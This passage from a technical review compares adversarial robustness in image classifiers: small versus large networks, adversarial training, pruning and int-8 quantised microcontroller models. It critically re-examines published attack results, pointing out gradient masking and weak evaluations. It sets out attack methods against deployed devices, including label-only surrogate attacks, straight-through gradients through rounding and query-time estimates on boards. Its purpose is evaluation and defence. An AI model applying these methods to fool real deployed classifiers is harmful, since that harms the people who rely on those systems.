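| ConvNeXt | 87.73% | 61.67% | 15.15% | 12.73% |

MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 both ended at zero accuracy, and under PGD they differed by four images. FGSM left a nine-point gap between them, but PGD found adversarial examples within the budget for almost all the images FGSM missed. The FGSM ranking therefore reflects how well the networks withstood a single step. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some design features borrowed from transformers, was the exception at 12.73%. This may be real robustness, or its cross-entropy gradients may have partly vanished. An attack that uses a margin loss would help distinguish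 the two.

Two networks can both have zero accuracy under attack and still differ in robustness. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for three images are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 pixel levels on one network and 1.2, 2.0 and 3.2 on another. A good attack with a budget of 4 levels succeeds on all three images on both networks, even though the second requires perturbations four times as large. With a budget of 1 level, it would succeed on all three images on the first network and none on the second. A minimum-norm attack would also reveal the difference, because it searches for the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

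*Integrated Robust Optimization for Lightweight Transformer Models in Low-Resource Scenarios* reports that three sizes of MobileViT classified almost no images correctly under PGD and its momentum version, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Some ordinary vision transformers still classified a few images correctly under the same attacks. The paper concludes that aggressive compression reduces adversarial robustness. The gap could come from size, since the smallest MobileViT has 1.17% of the parameters of ViT-Base, the largest transformer tested.

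But the two families also differ in design, and one result from the same test counts against the article's conclusion. ViT-Tiny, which has about as many parameters as the largest MobileViT, was less accurate than the MobileViTs on both clean and attacked images. So the network with convolutions did better than the one of similar size without them. A fair test of compression would vary size within one family and use an attack budget small enough to leave some images correctly classified.

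### Comparing versions of one architecture

Juraev and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing 14 pretrained ImageNet networks from three families. They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner on 1,000 images, one per class, that all 14 networks classified correctly. The PGD budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. They raised it to 0.04 for a few example images.

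| Network | Parameters | Top-5 accuracy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, small | 2.5 million | 87.40% | 92.27% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 90.29% | 97.63% |
| MobileNetV3, large | 5.5 million | 91.34% | 91.10% |
| Inception V3 | 27.2 million | 93.45% | 73.33% |
| Inception V4 | 42.7 million | 95.3% | 48.57% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 55.8 million | 95.3% | 40.23% |

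Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five the network scores highest. Larger networks appear much harder to fool, except that the two smallest are in the reverse order. But the choice of images favours the more accurate networks, because an image that the least accurate of the 14 can classify is probably easy, and a better network has a large margin on it. This bias can't explain why the small MobileNetV3 withstood more attacks than MobileNetV2, because the small MobileNetV3 has lower clean accuracy.

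Juraev and colleagues credit MobileNetV3's result to its squeeze-and-excitation modules, which reweight the channels of a layer, and to its smoother activation function. They didn't test either feature separately. The two generations of MobileNet may also have been trained differently, which could matter as much.

The success rates on the Inception networks are suspiciously low. Carlini-Wagner has no perturbation budget, so a full run should fool an undefended network on practically every image. If Carlini-Wagner did that on Inception-ResNet V2, and the reported figure is a plain average over the three attacks, FGSM and PGD averaged only about 10%. If it fell short, the run was too short or badly tuned. Success rates had room to rise on these networks but almost none on the MobileNets, so the gap between the families is probably exaggerated.

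The VGG results separate the effects of size and architecture better. Across the four VGG networks, adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, raised clean accuracy by about one point and the attack success rate by 3.93 points for FGSM, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for Carlini-Wagner. Size can't explain these increases, because batch normalisation adds only 5,504 parameters to VGG-11's 133 million.

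Juraev and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes gradient masking more likely, but masking would lower the success rate of these attacks, not raise it. They also found that deeper VGG networks were more robust. VGG-19 has only 8% more parameters than VGG-11, so the added robustness may come from depth rather than parameter count, or the added depth may just have made the attacks less efficient.

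### Weak settings and unstable rankings

*Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) compared four attacks on five undefended networks. The two small, simple networks were a three-layer fully connected network and LeNet, an early convolutional network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The others were a shallow convolutional network, MobileNetV2 and VGG-11. The results are averages over five runs of each attack. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, in that order.

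| Network | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 33 / 24 / 32 | 91 / 76 / 27 | 11 / 32 / 12 |
| LeNet | 1 / 25 / 37 | 93 / 72 / 27 | 6 / 28 / 18 |
| Shallow convolutional | 86 / 45 / 43 | 72 / 83 / 44 | 86 / 78 / 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 / 75 / 11 | 96 / 54 / 11 | 17 / 75 / 5 |
| VGG-11 | 15 / 74 / 38 | 93 / 78 / 31 | 2 / 13 / 15 |

The models' robustness ranking changes in almost every column of the results table. On MNIST, MobileNetV2 ranked second of five under PGD but last under DeepFool. Zarras et al. attribute each result to architecture. They say, for example, that separable convolutions helped MobileNetV2 resist PGD, but they then need another explanation for why the same layers did not protect it against DeepFool.

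Poor attack settings are a simpler explanation. DeepFool reduced VGG-11's accuracy on MNIST by 93 percentage points, so the network's clean accuracy must have been at least 93%. Carlini-Wagner reduced the same network's accuracy on the same data by only two points, to no less than 91%. Neither attack has a perturbation budget, so Carlini-Wagner should have caused errors wherever DeepFool did. The most likely cause is too few optimisation steps.

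The fully connected network also did slightly better under PGD than under FGSM, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of a faulty evaluation. Zarras et al. acknowledge that they used fixed settings and did not tune PGD's step size or Carlini-Wagner's optimisation for each network. They also say that Carlini-Wagner's results were uneven because it does not rely heavily on gradients, but the attack follows gradients at every step.

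Accuracy loss is also a poor measure for comparing networks, because it can't exceed clean accuracy. A network that classifies 40% of clean images correctly can lose at most 40 points and may look robust for that reason. MobileNetV2's small losses on CIFAR-10 could come from failed attacks, low clean accuracy or both.

Larger networks can also look more robust than they are when the evaluation is weak. *Adversarial robustness assessment* reports attack success rates on several networks with a budget of 8 pixel levels. PGD succeeded on 89% of images against both LeNet and a WideResNet, so this comparison doesn't show that small networks are easier to fool. It succeeded on only 55% against a ResNet and 52% against a DenseNet, respectively three and two points more than the single-step attack.

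An undefended ResNet shouldn't withstand PGD that well. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNets kept between 0.8% and 3.5% accuracy at a similar budget. In the newer test, the article's own black-box attacks did much better than the gradient-based ones against the ResNet and the DenseNet, although with a slightly larger budget of 10 levels. These results suggest that the two networks' gradients were masked, perhaps by a saturated softmax, so their apparent advantage over LeNet is unreliable.

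### Capacity and adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that robustness needs a larger network than clean accuracy does. A robust classifier has to separate whole regions around the training images, not just the images themselves, which may require a more complicated boundary. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers with two and four filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. Ordinary training made it accurate, but adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.3 made it predict the same digit for every image. Only wider versions learned to resist the attack.

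One CIFAR-10 experiment, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

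After adversarial training, the wide network had 7.9 points more clean accuracy than the narrow one, but only 2.1 points more robust accuracy. Among images that each network initially classified correctly, the attack succeeded slightly less often on the narrow network (45.0%) than on the wide one (47.5%).

In more recent results, model size has a larger effect when training data are plentiful. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 and 100 million images from a generative model. The table gives RobustBench's results for these networks, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

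| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |

The first two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so the 4.9-point gap in their robust accuracy can't come from mistakes on clean inputs. Roughly tripling the number of parameters from 11 million added those 4.9 points, but a further sevenfold increase added only 2.7.

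The training recipe mattered more than model size. A ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had a robust accuracy of 43.2%. At about the same budget, a network of the same size trained with a newer recipe scored 15 points higher. Increasing the newer recipe's network from 11 to 267 million parameters improved robust accuracy by half as much.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas for how robust accuracy depends on model size, amount of training data and quality of generated images. They report that earlier record-holding models had divided their computation poorly among these three factors. One of their networks beat the previous best with 20% less computation in training and 70% less for each prediction. Their largest network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

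The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, no matter how large the network is. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture appears to show. Extending the fitted curve down to microcontroller models would be guesswork, since ResNet-8 has about 140 times fewer parameters than ResNet-18.

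### Small networks after adversarial training

Neethunath and colleagues also trained their five networks adversarially, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 2/255, and again tested them at 4/255. The results look very poor for mobile designs.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
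| DenseNet-121 | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

Under Auto-PGD, MobileNetV2 classified only one of the 660 images correctly, while ConvNeXt kept an accuracy of nearly 74%. Neethunath and colleagues suggest that depthwise-separable convolutions make the mobile networks fragile, although ConvNeXt also uses depthwise convolutions. The ranking doesn't follow model size, since DenseNet-121 has less than a third of ResNet-50's parameters but was 19 percentage points more accurate.

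Training seems to have failed on several networks. About 55% of the images in the full dataset are benign, so a classifier that always answers "benign" should score about 55%. EfficientNet-B2 scored less than that on clean images, and ResNet-50 scored only slightly more. Three networks were far more accurate under FGSM than without an attack, and ResNet-50 was more accurate even under PGD.

Label leaking could have caused such figures. Another possible cause is an error in switching batch normalisation between training and testing modes, since the four networks with strange results all use it and ConvNeXt doesn't. Each network was trained only once, so chance could also have contributed. These results are weak evidence that a mobile network can't become robust.

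Other tests suggest that fairly small networks can gain some robustness. The ResNet-20 in Croce and Hein's tests scored only about eight points below a ResNet-18 with 40 times as many parameters, although the two were trained differently.

Adversarial training also made MobileViT more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Integrated Robust Optimization for Lightweight Transformer Models in Low-Resource Scenarios* reports robust accuracy of up to 47.59% under PGD, up from almost zero before adversarial training. Larger versions were generally more robust than smaller ones. The training recipe had a strong effect here too, with a different loss raising the smallest version's robust accuracy by a reported 36.92%.

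The article's highest figure, 65.77% for the largest MobileViT, is for a perturbation budget of only 2/255, so it doesn't show an improvement on 47.59%. The article reports results only for FGSM, PGD and momentum PGD, not for AutoAttack.

Image size also makes it harder to compare MobileViT with ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 256×256 adds no information, but it gives an attacker who alters the enlarged version 64 times as many pixel values to adjust. The same budget of 8/255 allows a maximum L2 norm eight times as large, and the changes can include fine patterns that a 32×32 image can't contain. The ResNet-18 results above are for attacks on the original 32×32 images, so they don't show how much robustness MobileViT loses through its size or design.

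### Pruning to a given size

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually by setting them to zero, and trains the remaining weights further. It is a way to reach a given size without training a small network from the start. If 90% of the weights are pruned from a network with a million, 100,000 remain, and a fair comparison is with an unpruned network of 100,000 weights that had the same adversarial training.

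In *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) combined pruning with adversarial training, so that the network adapted to attacks as it lost weights. The pruned networks kept much of the large network's robustness. Small networks trained from scratch could not combine robustness with high clean accuracy, even when their initial weights were inherited from the large network. This suggests that part of the capacity Mądry and colleagues found necessary helps the network learn, and that a robust network may need fewer weights after training.

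Robust accuracy also depends on how a pruning method chooses which weights to remove. The usual approach removes those closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead gave every weight an importance score and adjusted the scores to lower the loss on adversarial examples. With the same number of weights remaining, its networks had higher robust accuracy than networks pruned by weight size, which suggests that a small weight can matter more under attack than on clean images.

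A pruned network may still be large for a microcontroller. If 10% of the weights remain and each needs one byte for its value and another for its position, the file shrinks to 20% of its original size. Scattered zeros also save no time in standard routines, which still multiply by them. Removing whole filters avoids both problems but leaves less choice about which weights to keep. For the same reason, attacking a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights set to scattered zeros still takes about 152 billion multiply-accumulates for 20 steps of PGD, unless the software skips the zeros.

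## Quantised classifiers on microcontrollers

Before a classifier goes onto a microcontroller, conversion software quantises it, replacing its 32-bit floating-point numbers with integers, usually of 8 bits. This hardly changes clean accuracy. The ResNet-8 that Costa and Pinto tested labelled 88.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly before conversion and 87.5% afterwards. Accuracy under attack can differ far more between the two versions, but the apparent gain in robustness depends on which adversarial images are used. One set reduced the original's accuracy to 6.6% and the 8-bit version's to 78.4%, while another reduced both to below 10%.

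### Scale, zero point and rounding

An 8-bit integer can take any whole value from −128 to 127. Two constants link it to the real number it stands for. The scale S is the size of one step, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero:

q = round(r / S) + Z

r ≈ S · (q − Z)

The first formula turns a real number r into an integer q, and the second turns q back into a real number. If q falls outside the range, the software replaces it with the nearest limit. With S = 0.05 and Z = −20, the number 0.73 becomes round(14.6) − 20 = −5, which converts back to 0.75. With these constants, the integers represent real numbers from −5.4 to 7.35, and every number between 0.725 and 0.775 becomes −5.

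Costa and Pinto used post-training quantisation, in which the software runs sample images through the trained network, records the range of values at each layer, and chooses S and Z to cover that range. A layer with a wide range therefore gets coarse steps. The inputs, weights and outputs of a single layer each have their own values of S and Z.

The layer itself multiplies and adds integers. TensorFlow Lite Micro gives the weights a zero point of 0, so one output value, leaving out the bias, is

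q_y = Z_y + round((S_x · S_w / S_y) · Σ (q_x − Z_x) · q_w)

where x, w and y stand for input, weight and output. The sum builds up in a 32-bit total, and the ratio of scales converts it to the output's steps. The network rounds again at every layer. A 16-bit integer has 65,536 values instead of 256, so the steps are 256 times finer over the same range.

### Zero slopes and sudden jumps

Rounding is a step function whose derivative is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so a single rounding operation stops the gradient from reaching anything before it.

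An attacker can instead estimate the slope by nudging the input up and down by a small amount h and dividing the change in the output by 2h. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the output moves in steps of 0.05. With h = 0.001, the nudge crosses a jump 4% of the time, and the estimate is 0.05 / 0.002 = 25. Otherwise it is zero. The estimates average to the true slope, but no single estimate is close to it.

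Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way on their CIFAR-10 networks and found that, on average, 70.2% of the entries were zero for the floating-point network, 72.7% for int-16 and 88.2% for int-8. The increase at int-8 is expected from the staircase. The 70.2% for the floating-point network is odd, because an ordinary network should respond at least slightly to almost every pixel. A saturated softmax could explain it, since tiny changes in a probability near 1 disappear even in 32-bit arithmetic.

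Rounding the activations is the main reason a quantised classifier's output changes in steps as the image changes. If only the weights are integers, the output still varies continuously with the image. In *Impact of Low-Bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), Bernhard and colleagues found vanishing and exploding gradients when they quantised activations. According to Costa and Pinto, they did not find these problems when they quantised only the weights.

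Rounding also changes the perturbation. Suppose one step of the network's int-8 input equals one pixel level, and a score sums 100 pixel values, each weighted by 0.01. If an attack raises every value by 0.4 levels, the floating-point score rises by 0.4, but the int-8 network rounds every pixel back to its original value and its score doesn't change. If the attack raises every value by 0.6 levels, each increase rounds up to a full level, so the int-8 score rises by 1.0, compared with 0.6 in floating point.

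The same thing happens inside the network. With a scale of 0.05, when an activation rises from 0.774 to 0.776, its stored value jumps from 0.75 to 0.80, a change 25 times as large. Costa and Pinto call these effects quantisation shift. Across thousands of activations, the rounding errors partly cancel, which is why conversion reduces clean accuracy so little.

### Ten attacks at three precisions

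Costa and Pinto attacked three small classifiers: the MLPerf Tiny ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, the MLPerf Tiny DS-CNN person detector on visual wake words, and another DS-CNN that sorts photographs of coffee plants into four classes of disease. Each had floating-point, int-16 and int-8 versions.

Six of the ten attacks use gradients: PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack, JSMA and EAD. JSMA makes large changes to the most influential pixel values, and EAD is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the L1 norm of the change. Square Attack and ZOO use the network's scores instead, and ZOO runs Carlini-Wagner with gradients estimated from them. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only labels. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in random steps, while GeoDA fits a flat surface to the nearby decision boundary.

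They tuned each attack to push the floating-point network below the accuracy of random guessing, then rounded the resulting images and ran them through the integer versions. The perturbation sizes therefore differ between attacks, so the table doesn't rank them. It gives accuracy over all CIFAR-10 test images used, including those the network misclassifies without an attack. The third column divides the reported L1 length by the number of pixel values (3,072) and converts the result to levels out of 255, assuming pixels run from 0 to 1.

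| Attack on the floating-point network | Mean L2 length | Mean change per value, in levels | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 0.27 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| EAD | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| JSMA | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.26 | 1.11 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
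| ZOO | 0.31 | 0.37 | 24.7% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 47.3% | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 0.65 | 2.76 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.19 | 0.68 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 0.77 | 3.07 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

The int-8 network kept 75.7% accuracy under the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 5.6% under the L-infinity version, so results from a single attack can be misleading. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 9.8% with a budget of only 0.004, which is about one pixel level and an eighth of the usual 8/255.

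The pattern was similar on the other two classifiers. On transferred DeepFool images, the int-8 person detector kept 69.9% accuracy and the coffee classifier 40.6%. Under AutoAttack, they kept 2.2% and 9.5%.

Two effects seem to produce the high figures. The first is that minimum-norm examples are fragile, because they stop just past the boundary. Costa and Pinto ran DeepFool with a final stretch of 0.8%, so its CIFAR-10 images lay only about 0.0006 beyond the estimated boundary in L2 distance.

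The int-16 column isolates this effect, because 16-bit steps are too fine to erase a change of a quarter of a pixel level. DeepFool lowered the floating-point network's accuracy by 81.7 points, and conversion to int-16 restored 39.5 of them, or 48%. On the person detector, conversion restored 51% of the loss. Both figures are close to the half expected if conversion moved the boundary slightly towards an image as often as away from it. On the coffee classifier, conversion restored only 6%, probably because DeepFool's perturbations there were ten times as long, so the same 0.8% stretch moved the images ten times further past the boundary.

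The second effect is that rounding erases small changes, which matters mainly at int-8. DeepFool and L2 Carlini-Wagner changed each pixel value by about a quarter of a level on average, so most of those changes could disappear in rounding. AutoAttack's perturbations were twice as long as DeepFool's, and L-infinity Carlini-Wagner's were more than three times as long. Both were large enough to survive rounding and went well past the boundary.

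A large perturbation isn't enough to make an attack transfer, as the GeoDA row shows. GeoDA changed each value by three levels on average, yet its images transferred poorly to both integer networks. Without gradients, it took an inefficient route to an error, and it too stopped when it had only just caused one.

Costa and Pinto report PGD separately, as curves over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, the floating-point and int-16 curves coincide, while int-8 accuracy stays flat and then drops in jumps. The budgets ran from 0.0002 to 0.0008, at most a fifth of a pixel level. Rounding to whole levels would have restored every clean image, so the drops suggest that the network's input steps didn't line up exactly with pixel levels. Some clean values may have been so close to the edge of a step that a tiny perturbation moved them over it.

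### Direct attacks that missed nearby errors

Costa and Pinto also ran the four gradient-free attacks directly on the integer networks. Each cell in the table gives the int-8 network's accuracy under the direct attack, then under the transferred attack, which uses images computed on the network's floating-point version with the same settings.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Visual wake words | Coffee plants |
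|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 87.5% / 39.6% | 84.0% / 64.0% | 97.0% / 92.0% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 67.8% / 56.3% | 64.6% / 51.7% | 65.2% / 38.9% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 82.3% / 29.9% | 86.0% / 67.7% | 78.7% / 59.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5% / 69.7% | 91.0% / 91.0% | 1.0% / 43.8% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% / 66.2% | 91.0% / 91.0% | 4.5% / 45.2% |

In all nine comparisons, the score-based attacks lowered the quantised network's accuracy more when they were transferred from the floating-point version than when they were run directly. With a budget of 0.015, just under four pixel levels, Square Attack reduced the int-8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 82.3% when run directly and to 29.9% when transferred. Adversarial examples within the budget therefore existed for most of the images, but the direct attack failed to find them. An evaluator who ran the attack only on the int-8 network would have overestimated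 its robust accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

The int-8 network's rounded scores cause a form of gradient masking. Square Attack doesn't compute gradients, but it relies on small improvements in the scores. TensorFlow Lite's int-8 softmax reports probabilities in steps of 1/256, so with two classes, every logit margin above about 5.1 gives the same top value. An attack that lowers the margin from 9 to 6 is closer to changing the classification, but the reported probability stays the same. The int-16 network reports probabilities in much finer steps, and running Square Attack on it directly reduced accuracy to 16.4%, compared with 37.4% for the transfer attack.

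On the int-8 CIFAR-10 network, ZOO left the images unchanged, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 87.5%. This would happen if all of ZOO's estimated gradients were zero.

On CIFAR-10 and coffee plants, the label-only attacks did far better when run directly on the target model than when transferred from another. They don't depend on small changes in score, and they could make their perturbations as large as necessary. On visual wake words, a person-detection task, they had no effect at any precision, including floating point. AutoAttack cut the floating-point model's accuracy to 1.3%, so small perturbations could make it fail. The label-only attacks were therefore probably badly configured or faulty on this task.

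### Did quantisation move the boundary?

Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision increases the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, which makes int-8 networks more robust. Their main evidence is the size of the perturbations that the label-only attacks needed. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's perturbations had a mean L2 length of 0.19 in floating point, 0.21 at int-16 and 1.38 at int-8. On the coffee classifier, the mean rose from 7.15 in floating point to 25.56 at int-8.

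The transferred AutoAttack images show that the Boundary Attack's average L2 length of 1.38 on CIFAR-10 was more than six times too long. Their budget of 0.004 limits the L2 length of the perturbation to 0.22, and the mean was 0.17. The int-8 network still misclassified 90.2% of them, and its ordinary mistakes can account for at most 12.5 percentage points of that. Most images therefore had an int-8 error within about 0.22. The Boundary Attack ran for at most 500 iterations, and it probably stalled once its steps became so small that rounding erased them.

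Costa and Pinto's second argument is that DeepFool images made for the floating-point network fool the int-8 network less often. This shows only that a perturbation fitted closely to one network's boundary often misses another's, and doesn't measure the distance to the int-8 boundary. They also cite a geometric model by Gorsline and colleagues in which that distance grows as weight precision falls. The attack results are compatible with a small increase in distance but not a sevenfold one.

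They also argue that quantisation misaligns gradients, so an attack on the floating-point network moves the image in the wrong direction for the integer one. As evidence, they report the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.99 for the coffee classifier and 0.00 for the other two, at both int-16 and int-8.

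AutoAttack's perturbations worked almost as well on the int-8 network as on the network they came from, and the PGD curves for floating point and int-16 were indistinguishable. AutoAttack's images could hardly have transferred if the networks' CIFAR-10 gradients were really at right angles. A perturbation of length 0.17 in an unrelated direction typically moves a 3,072-value image only about 0.003 along the target network's gradient, whereas DeepFool needed an average of 0.08 to fool the floating-point network.

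The similarity of zero more likely comes from the measurement itself. Because the integer networks have no exact gradient, Costa and Pinto first converted them back to floating point. This removes the rounding of activations, so the only remaining difference is slightly altered weights. Sixteen-bit weights should be almost identical to the originals, which makes a similarity of zero very hard to believe. Many software routines return zero when one of the vectors is all zeros, and a saturated softmax would produce all-zero gradients.

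### Gradients through the rounding

A direct white-box attack on the int-8 networks would have tested the boundary claim better. Costa and Pinto rule it out, arguing that the decimal point's position varies within each layer, so the gradient can't be calculated and the straight-through estimator doesn't apply.

That seems too pessimistic. Under their own definition, a white-box attacker knows all the scales and zero points. The attacker can therefore reproduce the integer arithmetic, including the rounding, in ordinary training software and apply the straight-through estimator to each rounding step. TensorFlow's quantisation-aware training, which prepares a network for conversion by simulating the rounding while it learns, uses the same estimator. The attacker's gradient is approximate, but the attacker can check whether the attack worked by running the altered input through the real integer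 network.

Researchers have run gradient attacks on quantised networks outside the microcontroller setting. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from Fraunhofer FOKUS, generates each adversarial example on the same network it tests. Weights and activations have the same reduced precision, while gradients and biases keep full precision. The five attacks are FGSM, JSMA, L2 Carlini-Wagner, the Boundary Attack, and a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image.

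The Fraunhofer team reports that Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack still succeed at a high rate on quantised networks. Integer activations alone therefore don't make a network safe. The team also concludes that quantisation offers some protection, because the attacks need larger perturbations. This conclusion has the same weakness as the Boundary Attack result on CIFAR-10. Rounding can make the search harder without moving the nearest misclassified input, so the attack returns a larger perturbation than necessary. Transferring examples from the floating-point version and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image would help show whether quantisation protects the network or only hinders the search.

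### A surrogate trained on predicted labels

All the transfers so far assume that the attacker has the floating-point version of the target. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues assume much less in *Breaking TinyML* (*IEEE Micro*, 2026). Their attacker has temporary physical access to the device and unlabelled images like those the network was trained on, but sees only the predicted label. The attacker knows that the network uses 8-bit integers, but not its architecture or weights.

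The attacker first collects the target's predictions on 50,000 images and trains a surrogate model to imitate them. The attacker then runs FGSM and PGD on the surrogate, which has ordinary gradients, and feeds the resulting adversarial images to the target. The targets were the two MLPerf Tiny image models, and the surrogates were much larger standard networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the int-8 target on 82.7% to 83.8% of images.

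The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The floating-point targets had their own surrogates.

| Target | Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Int-8 | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Float-32 | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| MobileNetV1, visual wake words | Int-8 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| MobileNetV1, visual wake words | Float-32 | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

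PGD lowered the int-8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 47.3 points without access to its weights or scores. This is good evidence that integer arithmetic doesn't protect a network whose labels an attacker can observe. On visual wake words, FGSM lowered accuracy by only 12.7 points and PGD by only 10.4.

Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class network is harder to fool because it has a single simple boundary, and the attack must change images more to cross it. The earlier AutoAttack results count against this, because a perturbation budget of about one pixel level reduced a person detector of the same design to 2.2% accuracy. The other explanation Huckelberry and colleagues offer, a poor surrogate, fits better. The surrogates for this task reached only about 70 to 72% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the target. A yes-or-no label also gives the surrogate less to learn from than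 a choice among ten classes.

The paper also claims that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. The floating-point results don't support this. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered accuracy by 44.6 points in floating point and 47.3 at int-8. That 2.7-point gap could easily be chance, because with 1,000 images the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points. On visual wake words, PGD did slightly more damage to the floating-point network.

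The paper's argument rests instead on a change in ranking. Against int-8 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate attack beats the score-based attacks, whose best result was a drop of 19.7 points. In floating point, Square Attack beats the surrogate attack, with a drop of 82.2 points. The ranking changes because Square Attack became much weaker at int-8, while the surrogate attack performed almost equally on both versions. The paper's explanation is that an unquantised surrogate avoids the problem rounding causes for direct attacks. That describes a useful way round gradient masking, but not a weakness that only integer hardware has.

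The comparison also uses different perturbation budgets. Huckelberry and colleagues copied the competing results from Costa and Pinto, where L-infinity Square Attack could change each pixel value by less than four levels, while the surrogate attack could change each by up to eight. The target networks also differed, with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 87.5% in Costa and Pinto's experiments and 85.3% in Huckelberry and colleagues' experiments. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same network at 8/255.

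The experiment also lacks a control surrogate trained without querying the target. The surrogates learned from CIFAR-10's training images, whose correct labels are public. An attacker could train a similar network on those labels instead, and its adversarial examples might transfer just as well. Networks trained separately on the same data agree on most images, so 83% agreement between two classifiers that are each about 84% accurate doesn't show how much the queries contributed.

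Keeping the weights secret seems to help. An attacker with the floating-point model reduced an int-8 ResNet-8 to 9.8% accuracy with a budget of one pixel level, while an attacker who saw only the predicted labels left a similar network at 38.0% with a budget of eight. The two experiments used different attacks, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the benefit of secrecy. Both tested only digital changes computed separately for each image, so they offer no evidence for the paper's warning about reusable stickers and printed patterns.

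### Query time on three boards

An attack that queries the target can run only as fast as the device responds. Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three microcontroller boards and multiplied the average time per query by the number of queries each attack requires. The table gives the estimated hours for attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Queries | NUCLEO-F401RE | NUCLEO-G474RE | NUCLEO-H743ZI2 |
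|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 50,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 1 million | 67.8 | 35.3 | 9.3 |
| Square Attack, L2 | 2 million | 135.6 | 70.6 | 18.5 |

One query took about a quarter of a second on the slowest board. The camera interface limited the fastest board to 30 images a second. For visual wake words, the surrogate attack took 2.2, 1.2 and 0.5 hours on the same boards, and L-infinity Square Attack took 43.9, 23.6 and 9.3 hours.

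The ratio of 20 between the first two rows is the ratio of their query counts. It depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter, because the surrogate needs its 50,000 queries only once, while Square Attack needs up to 1,000 for every image. For fewer than 50 images, Square Attack makes fewer queries. The table doesn't account for Square Attack stopping early on images where it succeeds, but it succeeded on so few at int-8 that this would reduce the query count only slightly.

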